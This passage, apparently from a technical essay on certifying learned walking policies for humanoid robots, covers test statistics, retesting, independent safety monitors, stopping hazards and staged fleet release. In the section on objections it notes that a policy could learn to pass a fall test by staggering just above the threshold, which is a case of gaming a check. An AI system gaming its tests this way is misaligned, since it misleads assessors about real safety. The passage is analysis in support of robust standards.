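If the real robot passes all 300 ordinary trials, the results support an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate per episode. At 180 episodes an hour, that still allows 1.8 failures an hour. With 30,000 failure-free simulated episodes, the maker could claim a limit of 1 in 10,000, but only by assuming that the simulator misses almost none of the real robot's failures.

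A certificate should print both numbers, with the assumption written between them. The maker might assume that real friction is never more than 0.05 below the measured value and that the floor is free of oil. A site manager can check these conditions, but not a general statement that the simulator is "validated".

**Retesting.** A retrained network needs new evidence, and the standard also has to allow for repeated attempts, each of which could let an unsafe policy pass by luck. It can keep the total risk below 5% by halving the permitted chance at each attempt, starting at 2.5%. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000, attempt number k then needs about

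(3 + 0.69·k) / 0.001

failure-free episodes. That is about 3,690 for the first attempt, 4,380 for the second and 9,920 for the tenth. In simulation, the additional episodes take seconds. The rule works only if the maker reports every failed attempt, so an assessor needs access to the test logs.

Paired trials may no longer apply after retraining, because they measured the simulator's errors for the old policy's movements. Those errors may differ for a new policy that takes faster steps. A standard could let the maker reuse old trials where the new policy's joint speeds and contact forces stay within the range already measured, and require new trials outside that range.

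Regulators may prefer a lighter approach. A proposal from the Netherlands, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would regulate vehicle AI through the maker's organisational processes, so that regulators would not have to re-approve each model update. This would suit makers that update their software often, but good processes cannot show that a particular retrained walking policy still climbs wet stairs.

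### Objections to a coverage standard

Cost is a serious objection, mostly because of the physical trials. At 100 trials a day, the 400 paired trials in the table take four days for each version of the policy. A maker that releases an update every month would need 48 days a year for them, plus any time to repair damaged robots. Prather and Keller counted more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies, and many of those companies are probably too small to test on this scale. A standard could set lower requirements for a light robot in a fenced area than for a heavy one in a busy corridor.

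If the standard publishes its test conditions, makers will train on them. This does no harm where the conditions match real use, because a robot trained for wet gratings should walk better on wet gratings. It becomes a problem when a policy learns to pass the test without walking better. For example, if a fall is defined as the body dropping below 30 centimetres, a policy could learn to stagger at 31. Similarly, retraining ANYmal against one adversary left it vulnerable to another.

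Assessors can reduce this problem by keeping some conditions, disturbances and failure checks secret and replacing them regularly. Suppose a policy fails in 0.1% of published tests and 0.4% of comparable secret ones. The gap suggests that the maker has tuned the policy to the published tests, and the assessor should use the higher figure. But each time a maker learns its result on the secret tests, it gains some information about them, so they also become less reliable with repeated use.

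False precision is the hardest objection to answer. A buyer who reads "98% coverage, failure probability below 0.01%" may conclude that the robot is safe, although the first number depends on how finely the maker divided the conditions and the second depends on the simulator. The UN approach avoids this by not setting numbers, but each assessor must then decide what "reasonable" coverage means.

A first edition could standardise the reporting and set few pass marks. Every maker would have to report the same items, including untested combinations, physical effects missing from the simulator, search budgets and the result from real trials alone. Buyers could then compare robots, and researchers could check whether any of the figures predict falls in service.

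### Independent safety functions

Makers can also limit the harm the policy can do, accepting that they will never fully validate it. This is the usual approach for industrial robot arms. A separate, simpler system, which engineers can verify by conventional means, monitors speed, force or distance to people and stops the machine if it breaches a limit.

The benefit of a monitor depends on whether it and the policy fail for different reasons. Suppose a policy brings the robot dangerously close to a person once in 1,000 hours, and a distance monitor misses 1% of such cases. If these failures are independent, a dangerous approach gets past the monitor once in 100,000 hours. But suppose 10% of the dangerous approaches happen because dust has blocked a depth camera that the policy and the monitor share. The monitor misses all of those and 1% of the rest, or 10.9% in total, so one gets through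 about every 9,200 hours. Giving the monitor a separate sensor would improve safety more here than a long series of additional tests on the policy.

A monitor can enforce a speed limit or keep the robot out of a room, but it cannot keep the robot upright. If the robot slips on a stair, the monitor can detect the fall but has few ways to prevent it.

### Why stopping is not simply safe

A protective stop automatically halts a machine when a safety function detects danger. An arm bolted to the floor stays in place when the system cuts the power and applies the brakes. A balancing robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power can cause the accident the stop is meant to prevent.

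The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. They warn that a humanoid may tumble or slump after a catastrophic failure and trap anyone underneath. A rigid pole of that height, tipping from an angle of 5 degrees, takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the ground, and its top lands at about 7 metres per second. A real humanoid's knees may fold, which would change how fast and where it lands.

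The time the robot takes to fall affects how early a monitor has to cut the power. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.9 metres while it falls. Adding the robot's height gives about 3.5 metres. If the monitor cuts the power when the person is closer than that, the robot could land on them. The distance is greater if the robot was also walking forwards.

A controlled stop keeps the motors running while the robot slows down, and may then lower it to the ground before cutting the power. This is usually much safer, but it depends on a working balance controller. If that controller is the learned policy, the protective function is not independent of the system it is supposed to guard against. The maker could install a separate conventional controller for stopping, but it would need to take over mid-stride, possibly after the policy has lost control.

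Four-legged robots can reach a safe state more easily on flat ground, where they can lie down on their bellies. On a staircase, lying down could send the robot sliding towards someone below. The problem is simpler for cars because they stay upright when they stop, but a British paper from September 2026 still lists open questions about which safe state a vehicle should reach after a fault and what should happen afterwards.

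Makers therefore have to test stops like any other behaviour, at different points in the stride, on stairs, with a load and after a push. If a robot falls in 2% of stops, testers need 149 stops for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. An oversensitive monitor can also make the robot less safe. A robot that normally falls once in 500 hours would fall about once in 50 hours if a monitor stopped it once an hour and 2% of those stops ended in a fall.

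### Restricted use and staged release

Keeping people away from the robot reduces the harm from failures that testing missed. If a robot falls once in 500 hours and someone is within reach 1% of the time, a fall endangers a person about once in 50,000 hours. This assumes that falls are equally likely whether or not anyone is nearby. That may be wrong, because workers often share the stairs with the robot, and someone usually walks over when it gets stuck.

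A maker can also exclude difficult conditions from the robot's permitted use. The robot that fails in 10% of episodes on wet gratings, and never elsewhere, would be safe if it stayed off them, but a person or a detector has to recognise each wet grating in time. If the robot's detector misses one in ten, it prevents 90% of the failures. The detector also needs its own test campaign.

Staged release starts with a few supervised robots and expands the fleet as evidence accumulates. Suppose ten robots work around the clock for 30 days without a dangerous failure. Those 7,200 hours show, with 95% confidence, that such failures occur no more than once in 2,400 hours on average. If the maker then runs 100 robots for 30 days, a failure rate within that limit could still cause 30 dangerous failures. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other knowledge should expect only a 9%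 chance that the month passes without one.

A slower expansion exposes fewer people. If the next stage adds only another 7,200 hours, the same limit allows three dangerous failures, and the chance of none rises to 50%. The standard could therefore cap each stage at a fixed multiple of the failure-free hours already completed. It would also have to specify what happens after a failure, such as a return to the previous stage until engineers have found the cause.

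Monitoring near misses can provide earlier warning. The European Commission presented tests of such indicators for vehicles, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, with an AUC of 0.883 out of a possible 1. For a walking robot, testers could count slips and sudden recovery steps, which happen far more often than falls. They would first have to show that these events become more common before falls do. Recoveries could also increase either because the policy has become better at catching stumbles or because the robot stumbles more as its gearbox wears out.

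Incident records need to state who or what was controlling the robot. A person can steer a humanoid remotely while a learned policy keeps it balanced, so a collision might be caused by the operator, the policy or a delay between them. The draft ISO 25785-1 excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so two similar-looking accidents could fall under different standards. A maker that counts remotely operated hours as evidence for autonomous walking includes hours in which a person may have steered around conditions where the policy would have failed.

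Software updates also interrupt the collection of evidence. If a fleet receives a retrained policy halfway through a stage, each policy has only half of that stage's evidence. A maker can send the update to a few robots first and keep the others on the old version. But when the update is an urgent repair, waiting for evidence leaves a known fault in service, while releasing it quickly could give every robot a new fault at once.
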